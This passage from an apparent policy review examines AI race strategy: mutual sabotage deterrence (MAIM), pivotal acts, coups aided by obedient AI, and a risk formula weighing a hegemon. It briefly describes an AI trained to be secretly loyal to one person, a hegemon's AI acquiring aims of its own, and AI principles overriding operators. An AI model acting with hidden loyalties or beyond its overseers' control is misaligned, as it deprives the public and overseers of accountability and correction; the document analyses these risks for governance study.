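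MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff, but *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) explains that MAIM works by preemption rather than retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. They think AI projects are currently easy to sabotage because the data centers are too big and hot to bury easily, most laboratories have poor security, and the supply of advanced chips is fragile. They see MAIM as a temporary arrangement that could hold for some years, until states have a more verifiable one.

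**Detection.** Wildeford and Delaney doubt that a government could tell how dangerous a foreign AI project had become, whereas a missile launch is unmistakable. Developers might spread the work over many sites, and a satellite photograph of a data center does not show what its models can do. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* raises the same objection. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy research institute IAPS, is more optimistic about access to information. It expects China to follow American projects closely because US security probably cannot prevent this. But many influential people in China doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence, so Chinese leaders might receive accurate reports without being alarmed.

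**Red lines.** Hendrycks and Khoja would treat an "intelligence recursion" as grounds for sabotage. The term means a huge fleet of AI systems developing the next generation of AI without human researchers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) replies that a government that waited this long might have no time left to act. A rival could also approach this red line in small steps, none of which would seem to justify sabotage. Drawing the line earlier is difficult because a model that is better at ordinary programming is usually better at AI research too.

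Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years between a recursion and superintelligence. They also argue that threats can work without exact limits. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on vital infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. The generals have not said how destructive the attack would have to be, and nobody has tested the threat by taking down the US power grid.

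Supporters of MAIM hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade rivals to accept inspections, but MIRI points out that without inspections a government cannot know when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest starting with limited sabotage, from which the rival would at least learn that it had gone too far.

Sabotage may slow a rival's AI development without stopping it. Developers can restart a spoiled training run from a saved copy. Even the Stuxnet worm probably affected only 11 percent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have damaged. In the tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other, and both continued developing AI more slowly.

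Sabotage may prevent dominance even if it only delays the leader. If the leader is six months ahead and sabotage delays it by six months, the lead is gone. The saboteur would have to repeat this whenever the leader moved ahead again, and a single failure could let the leader become dominant if it were close to a decisive breakthrough.

A threat of sabotage can itself be deterred. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US nuclear policy allowed a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack, so Chinese leaders might rather risk American dominance than nuclear war. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that either country could hit the hundreds of relevant targets without using nuclear weapons. He fears that each would watch the other with near-paranoia and might start a war over a misunderstanding.

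Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM, and that agreed steps of escalation would reduce them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) partly agrees, finding that a regime of mutual sabotage raises the risk of escalation but that an unrestrained race does too. It predicts that the regime would be temporary, because better hardware and algorithms will keep changing the targets for sabotage.

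MAIM also has a weakness against misuse. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), AI projects would need security strong enough to keep their models from terrorists and criminals, but weak enough for foreign governments to see their progress and sabotage them. The range of security that meets both needs may be narrow, because a criminal group with good AI could use some of the methods of a national intelligence agency. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, a defender of MAIM suggested that stealing a rival's model is also a way to prevent dominance, since it narrows the gap between the two countries. But each theft gives the model to another organization, which may not protect it well.

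### Alternatives to threats of sabotage

Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small advances, at different times in different fields, so no single moment would give anyone the chance to dominate. The United States and China could then promise not to attack each other's AI projects, gather better intelligence on those projects and invest enough to avoid falling far behind. Most of the effort would go into resilience, including protecting infrastructure better and preparing to recover from disasters. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise want the United States to be able to withstand AI-enabled aggression whoever leads the race.

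If progress is as gradual as Mazarr expects, a preventive war is less likely, but so is a hegemon. Measures that protect AI infrastructure from attack, such as dispersing and hiding it, would also make it harder for anyone to shut down a dangerous project later. MIRI would instead draw the red line earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centers. Governments could detect these activities more easily and stop them sooner, but the world would wait longer for the benefits of advanced AI.

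### Why planning a pivotal act could backfire

A company might also try to prevent dangerous AI on its own through a pivotal act against everyone else's hardware. One critic argues that merely planning such an act does damage long before anyone has the technology to carry it out.

If a company planned to become the hegemon, other companies would learn of the plan, if only because employees change jobs. They would have reason to fear for their property and perhaps for their staff, so they would hurry to build their own AI first. Governments and outside researchers would be less willing to cooperate with the company. As it grew, its employees would trust each other less, because anyone who objected to the plan might expose it. If the company did build its AI first, its leaders would feel pressure to decide quickly whether to attack the rest of the world's computers, before anyone could stop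 them, and haste would make a bad decision more likely.

The critic agrees that somebody has to prevent the spread of dangerous AI, but denies that the first company to build a safe AI must do it. The company would probably develop other surprising capabilities before reaching AGI, and could demonstrate them to influential people who had doubted the danger. Those people could then press governments to act. The critic even supports developing ways to disable computer hardware in an emergency, such as devices that emit an electromagnetic pulse, as long as AI companies are not the ones planning to use them.

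This alternative needs enough time for a company to give its demonstrations and for legislators to respond, which is possible if capabilities grow over several years. If they jump within weeks, the company that has the AI may be the only one ready to act. Even then, its action might lead to war if a nuclear power could not tell it from an attack by the company's government.

### Abuse, coups and mistakes

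The third danger Katzke and Futerman describe in *The Manhattan Trap* is that winning the race could destroy the democracy it was meant to protect. An AI system that could defeat foreign armies could also defeat its own country's army and police. Whoever controlled it, perhaps a company, a project director or a few security officials, would have an overwhelming advantage over everyone else in the country.

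Obedient AI also makes coups easier, because it can replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse to help or expose the plot. If AI reduced the conspiracy in the earlier example from 100 people to five, the chance of exposure would fall from 63 percent to about 5 percent.

Someone who helped train the system could also make it secretly loyal to one person. An official might then think that a legislature controlled the system, when every copy would follow that person's orders instead. The danger would be greatest early in a project, when a few people decide what the system will obey and outsiders know little about it.

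One safeguard would be an AI system that refuses illegal orders, as a good soldier should. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence would need principles that override its operators' instructions. Such a system would not be fully intent-aligned. Its makers would also have to decide what it should do when judges and politicians disagree about the law, and whoever decided this would have great power. A supporter of monopoly suggested another safeguard, control by an elected legislature. Both safeguards have to be in place before anyone can use the system to seize power, and a fast, secret race leaves little time to arrange them.

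A well-meaning hegemon could also make a disastrous mistake. The Soviet state suppressed genetics for years in favor of the false theories of the agronomist Trofim Lysenko. Geneticists elsewhere continued their work, and Soviet biologists could learn from them after Lysenko lost power in the 1960s. If a worldwide authority suppressed a correct idea, there might be nobody outside its control to continue developing it.

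The same problem arises if the hegemon's AI turns out to have aims of its own. Buterin objects to a single dominant AI because no other power would have any countermeasures left. With several comparable AI systems, the failure of one could still kill many people, but the others might contain it.

### Whether abundance would make a hegemon tolerable

Some supporters of monopoly expect AI to make it cheap to treat everyone decently. Giving each of eight billion people $12,500 a year would cost $100 trillion, close to today's world output. If output grew a hundredfold, that would be about 1 percent of it. These supporters think the main danger of a bad ruler is that moral progress might stop and the ruler's beliefs might last forever, which they consider better than mass death from weapons that anyone can make.

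The calculation shows that poverty would be unnecessary, but whether it would end depends on the ruler. Rulers seldom mistreat people only to save money. Some fear rebellion, and others want revenge, enjoy humiliating people or believe that heretics deserve to suffer. Obedient AI makes it cheaper to treat people well, but also to watch and punish them. A ruler who has it no longer depends on workers, taxpayers and soldiers, who have often won rights because their rulers needed them.

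Political freedom means being able to remove the ruler, so a ruler cannot use wealth to provide it. Someone who is well fed but can never vote, leave or protest may consider the hegemon a disaster, while someone who cares mainly about survival and comfort may accept it. Supporters and critics could therefore agree on every prediction and still disagree about whether to take the risk.

The reply does weaken the objection that a hegemon would keep everyone else poor. An indifferent ruler who gave away 1 percent of a vastly larger economy would make most people richer than they are today. But since nobody could enforce the gift, people would depend on that ruler and every successor to keep giving.

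### Adding the hegemon's own risk to the formula

The yearly risk of misuse was N × q × s, the number of capable actors times the chance that each one attempts an attack and the chance that an attempt succeeds. Let h be the yearly chance that the hegemon itself causes an irreversible disaster, by abuse, a coup, a mistake or loss of control over its AI. The yearly risk under a hegemon is then roughly

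N × q × s + h

Suppose there are 10,000 capable actors, q is 0.01 percent and s is 1 percent. The yearly risk without a hegemon is about 1 percent. If a hegemon reduces the number of actors to 100, the remaining risk of misuse is 0.01 percent. The hegemon makes the world safer only if h is below about 0.99 percent.

This limit depends heavily on how good the other defenses are:

| Chance that an attempt succeeds (s) | Yearly risk with 10,000 actors | Yearly misuse risk with 100 actors | A hegemon helps only if h is below |
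|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 63% | 1% | About 60% |
| 1% | 1% | 0.01% | 0.99% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.001% | 0.099% |

Almost any hegemon is an improvement if nothing else can stop an attack, but if defenses already stop 999 of every 1,000 attempts, a hegemon has to be extraordinarily safe to be an improvement.

Nobody knows the value of h, but changes of ruler alone could make it large. If each new ruler had a 10 percent chance of being ruthless enough to cause a disaster and a new one took over every ten years, h would be about 1 percent a year, which would cancel the whole benefit in the main example. With a new ruler every thirty years, it would be about 0.35 percent. Elections that could remove a bad ruler would lower the risk each ruler posed.

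The comparison also treats both kinds of disaster as equally bad. Humanity might rebuild after an attack that killed a fifth of its people, but it could not recover from a permanent tyranny. Someone who considered the hegemon's disasters three times as bad would divide the limit by three, to 0.33 percent, while someone who feared human extinction from misuse more than tyranny would raise it.

A war might break out on the way to dominance, which adds a one-time risk at the start, with probability w. Even a hegemon with a low h therefore needs time to make up for the danger of creating it. The following table uses the main example, where the yearly risk without a hegemon is 1 percent, and counts the war as a catastrophe.

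| Hegemon's yearly risk (h) | Years to make up for a 5% risk of war | Years to make up for a 20% risk of war |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6 | 25 |
| 0.5% | 10 | 45 |
| 0.9% | 56 | 246 |
| 1% | Never | Never |

A hegemon needed for only ten years, until better defenses were ready, would therefore be hard to justify if creating it carried a 20 percent risk of war. With a 5 percent risk it might be worthwhile, but only if h stayed below about 0.5 percent and the hegemon gave up its power after the ten years.

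A world without a hegemon could also have a catastrophic war. Suppose mutual sabotage led to one mistaken attack every twenty years on average, and one in ten of these grew into such a war. That would add 0.5 percentage points to the yearly risk. If a hegemon removed this danger entirely, the limit on h in the main example would rise from 0.99 to about 1.49 percent. But the hegemon would have to disarm the other nuclear powers or make their weapons useless, which is the threat most likely to make them attack first.
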